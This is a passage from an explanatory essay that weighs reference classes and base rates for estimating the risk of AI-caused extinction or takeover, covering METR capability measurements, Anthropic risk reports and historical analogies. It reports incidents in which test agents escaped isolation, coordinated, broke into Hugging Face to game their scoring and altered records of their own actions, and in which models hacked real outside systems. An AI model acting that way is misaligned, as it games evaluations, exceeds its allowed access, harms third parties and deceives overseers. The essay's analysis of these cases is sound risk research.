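Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, argue the opposite in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument has four main steps:

1. Developers don't write an AI system's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, and they can't read its goals from those numbers.
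2. This process produces systems that pursue goals, but not reliably the intended ones. Evolution shaped people to seek energy-rich food, and they went on to invent sweeteners with no energy in them.
3. For almost any goal, a system far more capable than people would do better by taking resources they need and by preventing them from changing it or switching it off.
4. People can't learn from failure here. Every test takes place on a system too weak to win, and the first serious failure of a stronger one would be the last. Engineers have a similar problem with space probes, which nobody can repair after launch.

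This is at least the right kind of argument to meet the test of relevance, because each step is a way that a feature of AI would make extinction more likely. The third and fourth steps depend on a gap in ability that doesn't yet exist, so evidence from 2026 is relevant mainly to the first two.

### Much of the technology already exists

Drexler's replicators could not hurt anyone because nobody built them, whereas AI is in wide use and improving quickly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete with a 50% success rate. This length, called the time horizon, is the time a skilled human would need for the task. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was doubling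 about every 3.6 months.

Other results from the same work fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view better. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests, said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and called for much more such work.

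AI already exists, unlike the self-replicating machines in the grey goo scenario. This difference affects the chance that someone builds a dangerous system, but not the chance of disaster if they do. Suppose a forecaster in 2020 gave a 20% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly everything by 2050, and a 10% chance that it would then cause human extinction, or 2% overall. If recent progress has raised the first figure to 80%, the total is now 8%. The 10% estimate hasn't changed, and it is still as untested as the danger from replicators.

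### Nobody can put a ceiling on the risk

Physicists could use the Moon as evidence about a risk they feared, and biologists could test another by feeding altered bacteria to mice. AI Impacts notes that AI researchers have no agreed method for calculating the risk of extinction, and no experience of anything more capable than all humans. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, calls the science of loss of control "nascent". Companies publish scores on tests for misalignment, but Cotra says it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game them.

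Developers can still study the models they have. In its *Risk Report* (2026), the AI company Anthropic argues at length that the danger from misalignment in its models is low. The company adds that it could be wrong if the models have hidden abilities, recognise tests more often than it thinks, or change their behaviour suddenly as they get larger. A blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had rated the same danger "very low" in its previous report.

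METR reviewed that argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, not because of safeguards or training that had given them good aims. They thought Anthropic's report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and weren't sure that its methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing from it.

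This evidence is more like the evidence on recombinant DNA than the evidence on colliders. The K-12 bacteria were safe because they were weak, so biologists could learn little from them about the risk of adding genes to a dangerous pathogen. Similarly, an assurance that depends on AI models being weak will no longer hold once the models improve, which may be soon. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

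Theory and observation showed that the fears about particle colliders were false alarms. AI has no comparable body of theory and observation to put a ceiling on the risk, which is a good reason to leave the collider scares out of the reference class but isn't evidence that AI is dangerous.

### There is no date and no agreed repair

Y2K turned out well partly because programmers knew what to fix and could copy each other's repairs. If AI had a repair like that, using AI safely would depend mostly on money and attention. Opinions differ on how far away such a repair is. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that careful training, inspection and regulation can make the risks "very small". Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that getting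 the risk that low would take many years of slower development. His group doesn't believe researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to align a superintelligent system.

The lack of a repair for AI therefore passes the test. If the harm from AI is real, it gives less reason to hope that people will prevent it as they prevented the worst of Y2K. The lack of a deadline is harder to interpret. A fixed date made people focus on the problem in 1999, but nobody could postpone January 2000, whereas AI companies decide when to train their next model. On its own, that difference is no reason to raise or lower the estimate.

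Amodei also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. This is a fair objection to treating a base rate as fixed, but it doesn't rule out using one. The risk of flying also depends on what pilots and regulators do, and accident rates already include the effects of their usual behaviour.

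### Systems that can pursue goals and resist correction

None of the four earlier hazards could work out what people were doing to stop it. Bacteria have evolved resistance to drugs, as Fleming warned, but they don't understand how they are being treated. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on AI being able to work out what people are doing to stop it, and until recently the evidence for this came mostly from contrived experiments.

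In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given many agents impossible tasks, and the agents were looking for ways to get a passing score anyway. The attack seemed mainly intended to reveal how the automatic scoring worked.

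Several details bear on resistance to correction. The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Some risked failing their own task to obtain information for the group. At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' dataset showed interest in altering the records of their actions, and about 7% did so. The investigators spotted only small trials of this but couldn't rule out subtler cases. In the cases they examined, the agents were trying to fool the scoring program rather than the people supervising them.

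This strongly supports the second step of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because training had rewarded high scores and the resulting systems pursued them by means that nobody wanted. It is much weaker support for the third step. The agents were trying to pass a test, they never found a general way to cheat, and their activity declined once many of their runs ended and Hugging Face cut off their access. The investigation did not cover whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.

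Another explanation, which follows from Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, is that people had failed to take ordinary precautions. Better isolation would have kept the agents apart and off the internet, without anyone having to fix their goals. But a leading AI company had meant to isolate them and failed. Anyone who relies on ordinary precautions is assuming that people will apply them well, even against a system that searches for gaps.

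Goal pursuit passes the test better than any other feature here, because there is a causal argument for it and people have now observed the mechanism. It matters most when forecasting an AI takeover or an extinction caused by one, and hardly at all when forecasting harm from a hospital's reliance on a faulty program, where Y2K is still a reasonable comparison. The incident doesn't show how much to raise the estimate, since agents that cheat on tests might be far less capable than systems that could defeat human efforts to control them.

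### The builders are giving the warning

A warning from a technology's builders deserves extra weight, though how much is uncertain. AI's builders have issued many. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published a 20,000-word essay on AI's dangers in January 2026 and wrote two more essays in the autumn calling for slower development. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, valued the January essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

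The size of the stated risk is more unusual than the warning itself. Berg's committee thought its experiments probably carried little or no risk. In a survey that AI Impacts cites, the median AI researcher gave a 5–10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on the wording of the question. Amodei told an Axios event in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going really badly, a vaguer outcome than the survey's.

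A 5% risk is more than 16,000 times the limit that Compton reportedly set for the atomic bomb. He told Pearl Buck that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. AI Impacts found few attempts to set such a limit for AI. In one of them, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that his own limit might be as high as 2%, which is still below the survey's median, if AI would answer humanity's greatest questions.

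Sceptics can reasonably ask whether people who put the risk at 5% or more and keep building AI really believe their estimate. Amodei answers that stopping would let authoritarian states build AI first and would give up great benefits, and that he thinks safe development is possible. Those views are consistent with believing the estimate. But biologists who feared mirror bacteria gave up their work on them, which is more convincing evidence of belief than any essay.

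The forecasts are easier to test because they give high probabilities, so a safe outcome would count against them more than it did against Berg's committee. But the high probabilities don't show that the risk is large, because the researchers who gave them had no better way to measure it than anyone else.

### Smaller incidents have already happened

There have been other cases besides Hugging Face. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more incidents in which its models got into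 outside systems without permission. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but an error had connected them to the real internet.

Choosing a reference class is difficult even here, because neither of the two rates describes what models do in general. The first, nine out of 43 (21%), comes from a test that gave the model unusual freedom to attack things. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts from its own tests and training and found only the four incidents it already knew about, or one in every 120 million. In huge numbers of those transcripts, the model had no opportunity to attack anything.

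These incidents show that AI systems sometimes take harmful actions their developers didn't intend. That rules out a false alarm in which the hazard doesn't exist, although the hazard could still prove far smaller than feared. The incidents are weaker evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe. Suppose such incidents were 90% likely by now if AI were on course for an attempted takeover, and 50% likely if it were an ordinary technology with ordinary security failures. They would then favour the takeover view by only 1.8 to 1.

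AI incidents also give people a chance to learn. The UK institute no longer enables internet access by default in its hacking tests. According to Cotra, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. On September 30 a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "Rogue AI", where METR's president testified (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). Early accidents made other technologies safer in a similar way, and Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the same of AI. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that safety measures that work on systems too weak to overpower humans may fail on stronger ones. The incidents so far can't show which view is right, so this feature could support either a higher or a lower forecast of catastrophe.

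### Developers can slow down, but not by much so far

In the recombinant DNA case, every scientist observed the moratorium while they looked for evidence. People don't always agree on restrictions when the danger is uncertain. Since about 2005, some people who search for extraterrestrial life have wanted to send messages into space, while others have feared attracting something hostile. AI Impacts reports that they debated the matter at several conferences without agreeing on rules. A 2023 open letter called for a moratorium on the most advanced AI, but none followed.

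In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay. When a new model advances the state of the art, the company also plans, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using it in research on improving later models.

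In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei called the six-week pause very substantial in a race where American companies are seldom more than a few months apart and seldom more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland's group estimated that the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The group wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers this neither feasible nor desirable.

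Critics think Anthropic is putting competition ahead of safety. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a list by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. It includes Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to slow or stop unilaterally if it couldn't show that its models were safe enough. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility and lists decisions that cost the company money, such as strict filters against biological weapons. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that a company that races to the front to set a good example makes its rivals race too.

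Developers' ability to stop affects whether a real hazard goes on to cause harm. A company in the AI race has slowed down voluntarily, which refutes the strong claim that none ever will. But the fear of falling behind limited that delay, and this fear had much less force for mirror bacteria, which offered little profit. A forecaster should therefore expect less restraint over AI than biologists showed, and give the successful moratorium on recombinant DNA less weight as a precedent.

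### Features that AI shares with the false alarms

Sceptics can point to features that support keeping AI in the class of failed warnings, and these have to pass the same test. Many of the people who warn about AI stand to gain from it. Anthropic published its essay on slowing down less than two weeks after selling shares to the public, and saying that a technology might end the world can make it sound like a good investment. Consultants also stood to gain from Y2K.

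However, AI companies also have an incentive to play down danger, because they want to look safe to customers and regulators as well as powerful to investors. After some of the 2026 incidents, Anthropic sent Congress a letter, which it later walked back, saying that a faulty set-up best explained them and that they weren't evidence of misaligned goals. Hype also made no difference to whether the warnings in Mazur's set proved valid. A company's self-interest is a good reason to discount its claims, but it is weak evidence about how dangerous AI is.

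Vague timing is a more serious problem. In 1951 Alan Turing wrote that "at some stage" people should expect machines to take control. Seventy-five years later, nobody can say that he was wrong, or how much longer it would be reasonable to wait. A warning without a deadline can keep circulating whether or not it is true, so undated warnings should include a disproportionate number of false ones. This mechanism passes the test and is a reason to give undated predictions less weight. It applies less to dated forecasts, or to METR's measurements, which anyone can compare with the next set.

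Fears of grey goo also relied on extrapolating a mechanism far beyond the evidence, and arguments about AI can do the same. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months for three more years, it would double ten times, from 27 hours to about 27,600, or nearly 14 years of full-time work. Like Drexler's calculation, this arithmetic is correct but assumes that nothing slows the doubling. It does start from a measured trend, which Drexler's didn't, but that trend has been measured only on certain kinds of task.

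It is also a stretch to assume that AI will soon improve itself without human help. Newsroom America reported that, according to METR, AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it could be interpreted in several ways. Outsiders can't check how far AI self-improvement has gone.

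The route from a capable system to human extinction is vaguer still. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody needs to know the route, just as a novice can be sure of losing to a chess champion without predicting a single move. That is a good answer if AI becomes that much stronger and the contest is as open as a game of chess. But a warning is harder to check when it doesn't specify the steps. Physicists could examine the four conditions for a strangelet disaster, and Smalley could attack the chemistry of an assembler. Narayanan and Kapoor ask for similar detail about how capability would turn into power.

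### What a failed prediction proves

Many people skip this comparison and just cite a past warning that turned out to be silly. In a 2024 Astral Codex Ten post, *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander discusses the popular argument that people should stop worrying about AI because kings and queens once feared coffee and tried to ban it, and nothing terrible happened. Alexander replies that other fears have come true, and asks why AI should resemble the false alarms more than those.

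Alexander then considers whether the story might support a better argument. It proves that people are sometimes wrong about danger, but nobody had denied that. It might be meant to show that most technologies don't go wrong, but one anecdote is weak evidence for that. He adds that many prophecies of mass death have come true, citing the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS.

One reader of the post knew someone who would object to the reply that nobody had predicted those disasters far enough in advance, which is a fair point about at least the Black Death and AIDS. Another proposed a stricter rule than Alexander had considered, that most threats don't materialise when the people promoting them gain from being believed. A third replied that any such argument is hard to apply to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who understand AI and don't obviously benefit from the scare.

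Alexander's reply refutes the argument from coffee, but not an argument based on a properly collected record of past warnings. If someone counted every comparable warning and found that 95% had failed, pointing to the 5% that came true would not answer them, because the count already includes those cases. A critic would have to argue that AI has features the technologies in those warnings lacked. A forecaster who thinks goal-directed systems pose a different kind of danger will give the record much less weight when forecasting AI takeover, but will still treat it as good evidence about AI's ordinary failures.

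## What risk do other reference classes suggest for AI?

Forecasters who set aside the record of failed warnings need another set of past cases to start from. The broadest search for one is Freitas-Groff's 2023 study, whose count of threatening inventions implied an extinction risk of about 0.5% to 6%. He also examined five other kinds of case. For each, he estimated the chance that AI far more capable than people would cause human extinction, the share of humanity's resources that such AI would come to control, or both. He uses the share of resources as his measure of takeover.

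### The arrival of a more capable species

Between about 38,000 and 2,000 BCE, as humans spread across the world, half of all large animal species died out. If superhuman AI would affect humans as humans affected large animals, the simplest estimate of the risk of human extinction is 50%.

Freitas-Groff then asks which other species count as more capable newcomers. Humans are one of eight species of great ape, and he knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven. Averaging 50% for humans with zero for the other seven gives 50% ÷ 8 = 6.25%. Other primates are fairly intelligent too, and including all 450 primate species gives 50% ÷ 450 = 0.11%. Counting genera (groups of closely related species) instead of species changes the answers.

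| Who counts as a more capable newcomer | Share of large-animal species lost | Share of large-animal genera lost |
|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 50% | 67% |
| All great apes (8 species, 4 genera) | 6.25% | 16.8% |
| All primates (450 species, 72 genera) | 0.11% | 0.93% |

The choice of divisor is the weakest step, and the test of relevance helps only a little. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt explains in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* why human hunters were unusual. Most predators don't wipe out their prey, because the prey evolve defences and predator numbers fall when prey become scarce. Humans could switch to other food, hunt in coordinated groups and use tools. Lemurs can do little of this, so their harmless record is weak evidence about AI, and dividing by 450 is hard to defend. But excluding every other primate leaves only one arrival to learn from, however many species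 went extinct after it.

The case for keeping chimpanzees in the class is stronger, because they show that greater intelligence doesn't always bring power over other species. Freitas-Groff quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice.

Humans also didn't cause all the extinctions. Steinhardt follows a scientific review that attributes those in Australia and on most islands almost entirely to people, but those in Eurasia mainly to climate change. He adds that one species usually drives another extinct only if it can multiply without the other. AI systems still need people to make their chips and generate their power, so the comparison with mammoths would fit better if AI no longer needed people. People also design and train AI, which gives them an influence over it that mammoths never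 had over humans.

Another problem is that the extinctions took tens of thousands of years. To estimate the risk for the first fifty years of superhuman AI, Freitas-Groff measured time in two ways. The first was calendar years, and fifty is too few for any of these extinctions, which implies no risk. The second was total computation. He expected AI to do as much within fifty years as all human brains had done by the time the large animals died out, which leaves the risk at 50%. Weighting the two equally gives 25%.

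Freitas-Groff also looked at animals that were not especially clever but were new to the place they invaded. Each predatory mammal introduced to an island raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while plant-eating mammals had no effect. A reader suggested the other human species that disappeared after *Homo sapiens* evolved as a closer comparison. Freitas-Groff replied that perhaps one of about 18 had died out because of us, the Neanderthals, which would be roughly 6%. He left this out of the study because the evidence was too unclear.

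### Hazards whose risk scientists have estimated

Another way to estimate the risk is to treat AI as one of many things that people say could end humanity, and to use scientists' estimates for the others. Freitas-Groff collected yearly estimates for asteroids, exploding stars, nuclear war, pandemics and several more. The highest was for bioterrorism, at 0.00112% a year, or 0.056% over fifty years. It came from fitting a curve to the death tolls of past attacks and extending it to 8 billion deaths. The average for the whole class over fifty years is 0.005%, about 1 in 18,500.

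He thinks these figures are probably too low for AI. Something like an asteroid impact is very unlikely to kill every last person, but a system that pursued goals might do so more easily because it could look for survivors. The figures also vary in quality. The asteroid estimates rest on a long geological record, while the estimate for nanotechnology, one in a million a year, depends on dangerous machines that nobody has built.

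An annual rate may also be the wrong measure because it includes years when nothing happens, such as the many years when no large asteroid hits the Earth. If most of the danger comes when superhuman AI first appears, a better measure is how deadly each event is once it happens. By that measure, the estimates range from 0.001% to 0.4% and average 0.12%, more than twenty times the fifty-year average.

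### Governments and corporations

Some people regard governments and large companies as an existing kind of superhuman intelligence, because they can do things that no individual could. Freitas-Groff measured how much these organisations control. US government spending is about 44% of the country's GDP, governments employ 18% of workers in rich countries, and corporations hold more than half of the world's assets. His average across several measures like these is 40%. He halved this to estimate that AI would control 20% of resources, because organisations took centuries of calendar time to gain this much control but would have needed less than ten years on the computing clock.

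The weakest step is separating an organisation from its members. People own companies, work for them and vote for governments, so much of what an organisation controls still belongs to people in some sense. They may also hand over resources to an organisation more willingly than they would to AI. Freitas-Groff made no extinction estimate here. He considered using the decline of minority languages but rejected it because he thought groups that lose their language have mostly been absorbed rather than dying out.

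The economist Robin Hanson finds the same comparison reassuring. In *AI Risk Again* (2023), he calls large organisations "super-intelligences" that people mostly keep under control. Leaders take more than their share at the expense of owners and customers, but competition keeps the losses tolerable. If AI made these losses two to four times worse, he thinks people would still do well in a rich and growing economy. Hanson focuses on how well people restrain corporations, so data on corporate assets can't resolve his disagreement with a forecaster who focuses on how much corporations own.

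### Faulty products and AI accidents

AI is also a product, so another reference class is product defects. Carmakers eventually recall 58.5% of car models for some fault and about 8% for a fault that could kill. Safety problems force 1.35% of new drugs off the market. Freitas-Groff's average for the class is 2.3%, but his estimates differ by a factor of almost three billion, depending on which defects he treated as similar to a catastrophe. The highest counts any recall, while the lowest multiplies the share of meat recalled by a one-in-a-million risk of death. Strict regulators also order more recalls, so a high recall rate can be a sign of safety. He considered this class one of the least informative.

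He trusted the record of AI accidents even less. He took reported harms from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, fitted several statistical curves to the number of deaths per year, and estimated the chance of a year with 8 billion deaths. Most of the curves gave a chance indistinguishable from zero. The highest gave about 0.01% a year, or 0.5% over fifty years (his summary lists 0.1%, which is the ten-year figure). None of the curves passed a test of fit to the data, since AI had killed people in a few dozen incidents at most. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are much better evidence about loss of control, but they would hardly change this calculation because it counts deaths.

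*Dark Speculation* (2025) examines a related method from insurance, the compound Poisson process. An insurer estimates how often damaging events happen and how much damage each one does. The expected loss is then

expected loss per year = events per year × average loss per event

This works for house fires because insurers have seen many of them. *Dark Speculation* argues that for AI, nobody can yet say what the events would look like, or how much harm would follow once AI had helped someone past a critical barrier, such as making a biological weapon. Forecasters would have to describe the possible events before they could estimate either number.

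### Wars, famines and epidemics

Steinhardt started from disasters that killed a large share of humanity, whatever the cause. He combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and divided each death toll by the world's population at the time. Seventeen events killed at least 1% of humanity in under ten years: eight famines, five wars and four epidemics. Eleven of them have happened since 1500, a rate of about 2% a year.

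Above the 1% threshold, the frequency of disasters was roughly proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is the share of people killed, so disasters that kill 10% should be ten times rarer than those that kill 1%. That gives a disaster that kills 10% a probability of 0.2% a year, or about 5% over 25 years.

Steinhardt doesn't apply the rule to extinction, and it would give too high a rate if he did. Setting *r* to 100% gives 0.02% a year. At that rate, humanity should have died out about 60 times in its roughly 300,000 years, so the rule must fail somewhere between a terrible disaster and extinction. It also fails for small disasters, since those that killed at least 0.1% of humanity happened less than half as often as it predicts.

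The rates may not be stable over time either. Older records miss many events, and the period since about 1960 has been calm. Steinhardt's wider list, which starts at 0.1% of humanity, includes nine famines from the first half of the twentieth century and only one from the second. He thinks that better farming may have reduced famines for good, but that the relative peace among great powers may be ending.

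None of the seventeen disasters was a technological accident, and Steinhardt accepts that this should lower the estimate for AI. But he also looked for what the causes of these disasters and of animal extinctions had in common. Apart from huge natural events, most involved either an organism that copied itself and that its victims weren't adapted to, or a coordinated group of people seeking land, resources or power. Unlike most other technologies, AI could fit both descriptions, because it can copy itself and developers could train many copies to work together.

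Steinhardt therefore added 10 percentage points for AI to the 5% chance that a disaster kills a tenth of humanity within 25 years. The 5% comes from history, but the 10 points are his judgement and can't be calculated from the seventeen disasters. The shared causes are a good reason to expect more danger from AI than from a typical invention, but they don't show how much more.

### AI as the next change in economic growth

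Hanson prefers a reference class of past periods of economic growth to one of disasters or inventions. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he found that three periods of steady growth fit estimates of world output over two million years well. Output doubled about every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting and every 909 years under farming. Under industry, he estimates that it will double every 6.3 years once the change from farming is complete. It now doubles about every 15 years, which he attributes to the world being only partway through the change. With the 6.3-year figure, growth in each period is more than 100 times faster than in the one before.

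If another change sped up growth by a similar factor, the economy would double about every two weeks. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), also by Hanson, says the most likely cause is machines as intelligent as people, because about two-thirds of income in rich countries pays for human labour. It predicts that the economy would double every week to month. Its own figures imply slower growth, since a 15-year doubling time sped up 60 to 250 times would be three weeks to three months.

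Hanson gives no probability of extinction, but he argues that this history makes a sudden takeover very unlikely. In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), he says that first movers gained a smaller advantage with each change. Britain began the Industrial Revolution, for example, but gained little on the rest of Western Europe, because ideas spread and the economies depended on each other. For a sudden takeover, a single AI project would have to outgrow the rest of the world combined, which no small group has ever done. *AI Risk Again* adds that the next change should take about a decade, long enough for ordinary testing to reveal AI systems with the wrong goals.

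The weakest step is drawing a pattern from so few changes. Brian Holtz objected that this kind of forecast relies on just two transitions in all of human history. Ege Erdil replied that any forecast needs some model, and that assuming today's growth will continue forever is no safer. *A note on historical economic growth* raises the possibility that growth accelerated continuously and there were never separate periods. Hanson's method also does badly on timing. Its three estimates for the next change were 1976, 1996 and 2072, and the first two dates have already passed.

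*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* points out that Hanson gets his reassuring decade by extrapolating from the same table of growth periods. But in 2008 he wrote that the change would take "a few years at most", which would leave much less time for testing. A reader of his 2008 post added that farming and factories were easy to copy, while a company can keep its AI on its own computers.

The largest difference is that both the groups that adopted the earlier changes and the groups that didn't were human. Hunters could take up farming, and their descendants often did. People can't become AI systems in the same way, so humanity as a whole could be in the position of those who kept to the old way of life, and growth statistics don't show what happened to them.

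### Analogies chosen for their conclusions

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that people should largely stop using analogies as arguments about AI. He accepts that analogies can explain or illustrate ideas, but objects that people pick them for the impression they leave. Another AI researcher compared training AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may seem charming and then attack its owner as an adult. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. The chimpanzee shows that a well-raised creature could turn dangerous, but it isn't evidence that this is likely.

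Optimists do the same thing. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson argued that robots that were part of our economy would be unlikely to exterminate us, just as nobody fears that short people will murder tall people in their sleep.

Barnett thinks an analogy becomes useful evidence when someone searches for every relevant case, including the ones that don't suit them, and works out the base rate. Freitas-Groff's study comes much closer to this than a single striking comparison does. But his species class contains only animals that evolved on their own, and none that another species bred to be useful to it, such as golden retrievers. Dogs would be an imperfect addition, because they are less capable than the people who bred them. Perhaps no animal has ever bred a more capable one, in which case the class can't be used to test the feature of AI that Barnett finds most reassuring.

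Some of Barnett's readers replied that his own forecast has the same problem. He expects people to shape AI systems to fill human roles in society and calls this a straightforward extrapolation of current trends, but a forecaster still has to choose which trends to extrapolate.

### Why takeover estimates are higher than extinction estimates

The table shows Freitas-Groff's results for the first fifty years of superhuman AI. For earlier inventions, the right-hand column gives the chance that a major invention transforms the world, which he uses as a proxy for control of resources.

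| Reference class | Chance of extinction | Share of resources AI controls |
|---|---|---|
| More capable species | 0 to 67%, average 6.7% | Near 0 to 50%, average 6.0% |
| Hazards with estimated risks | 0 to 0.06%, average 0.005% | No estimate |
| Governments and corporations | No estimate | 5% to 50%, average 20% |
| Product defects | Near 0 to 58.5%, average 2.3% | No estimate |
| AI systems so far | 0 to about 0.5%, average 0.07% | 34% to 69% |
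| Earlier inventions | 0.6% to 6.3%, average 3.9% | 1.3% to 17.8%, average 13.7% |

Part of the gap reflects a real difference between the outcomes, since a takeover could leave billions of people alive. Most wild mammal species have similarly survived so far, even though people use about half of the world's land.

The rest comes from how he measured the two outcomes. The very low extinction figures come from asteroids and similar hazards, which can't control anything and so don't appear in the right-hand column. The high takeover figures come largely from organisations and automation, for which his extinction estimates were either very poor or not comparable, where he made them at all. In the species class, where he could measure both outcomes directly, the averages are almost the same.

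The two columns also contain different kinds of number. A 20% chance of extinction means that humanity probably survives, whereas a 20% share of resources could mean that AI is certain to run a fifth of the economy, perhaps on people's instructions. The automation figures come from forecasts of how much work machines could do, and machines that do the work don't necessarily control the proceeds. Freitas-Groff has said that his takeover estimates don't rule out human control, so they are better read as estimates of how important AI will be than as the probability that people lose power to it.

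### How to reach a very high or a very low number

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) found no historical precedents or close analogies from which to estimate the risk of AI catastrophe, so it relied on experts' guesses, which ranged from zero (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to almost 100% (Yudkowsky). It also reports that experts fall into two camps. Those who see AI as a tool that people can control give low estimates, and those who see it as an agent that people can't control give high ones. This split resembles a choice of reference class, since tools belong with products and earlier inventions, while uncontrollable agents belong with new species.

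The highest extinction estimate in Freitas-Groff's study is 67%, which requires using the species class, counting humans as its only member, counting genera instead of species, and assuming that AI acts as fast as it computes. None of his classes supports Yudkowsky's near-certainty, which must rest on an argument about how AI works. A forecaster can get below 0.01% by treating AI like an asteroid or an exploding star, which assumes that AI's ability to pursue goals makes no difference.

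Most people's estimates lie in between, and they depend mainly on how seriously people take the comparison with human arrival. A forecaster who uses only two classes, human arrival at 50% and the measured hazards at 0.005%, would have to give human arrival a weight of 40% to reach the concerned group's median of 20%. To reach the sceptics' 0.12%, the forecaster would have to give it a weight of less than 0.25%, which means being almost sure that the comparison is irrelevant.

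## How should estimates from several reference classes be combined?

A weight of 40%, or of less than 0.25%, for human arrival only makes sense in a weighted arithmetic average, which multiplies each class's estimate by its weight and adds the results. There are other ways to average probabilities, and when the estimates are as far apart as 50% and 0.005%, the choice of method can change the answer by a factor of 100.

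### Two kinds of average

Suppose one reference class puts the risk of a disaster at 10% and another puts it at 0.001%. Their arithmetic mean is about 5%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen:

1. Convert each probability to odds. 10% becomes 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111, and 0.001% becomes about 0.00001.
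2. Multiply the odds and take the square root: √(0.111 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.00105.
3. Convert the result back to a probability: 0.00105/1.00105, or about 0.1%.

The arithmetic mean is correct if exactly one of the classes is the right guide and each is equally likely to be that one. The risk is then equally likely to be 10% or close to zero, which makes 5% overall. The geometric mean suits a forecaster who thinks both classes are imperfect measurements of the same risk, each as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. The best guess is then 0.1%, which is about 100 times higher than one estimate and 100 times lower than the other.

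The arithmetic and geometric means are both easy to manipulate. A forecaster can raise the arithmetic mean by adding one class with a high estimate, or lower the geometric mean by adding one with a negligible estimate. If two classes give estimates of 10% and 0.001%, the arithmetic mean is about 5% and the geometric mean is 0.1%. Cutting the lower estimate to one in a billion leaves the arithmetic mean at about 5%, because it barely depends on how low that estimate is, but reduces the geometric mean to 0.001%.

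Freitas-Groff estimated the chance that AI far more capable than people would cause human extinction within fifty years of its arrival. The arithmetic mean across his reference classes is 3.75% and the geometric mean is 0.03%. Some of his estimates were zero, and a single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaced each one with the next-lowest estimate. This probably explains why his geometric mean for AI accidents (0.14%) is about twice the arithmetic mean (0.07%), when it should be lower with probabilities this small.

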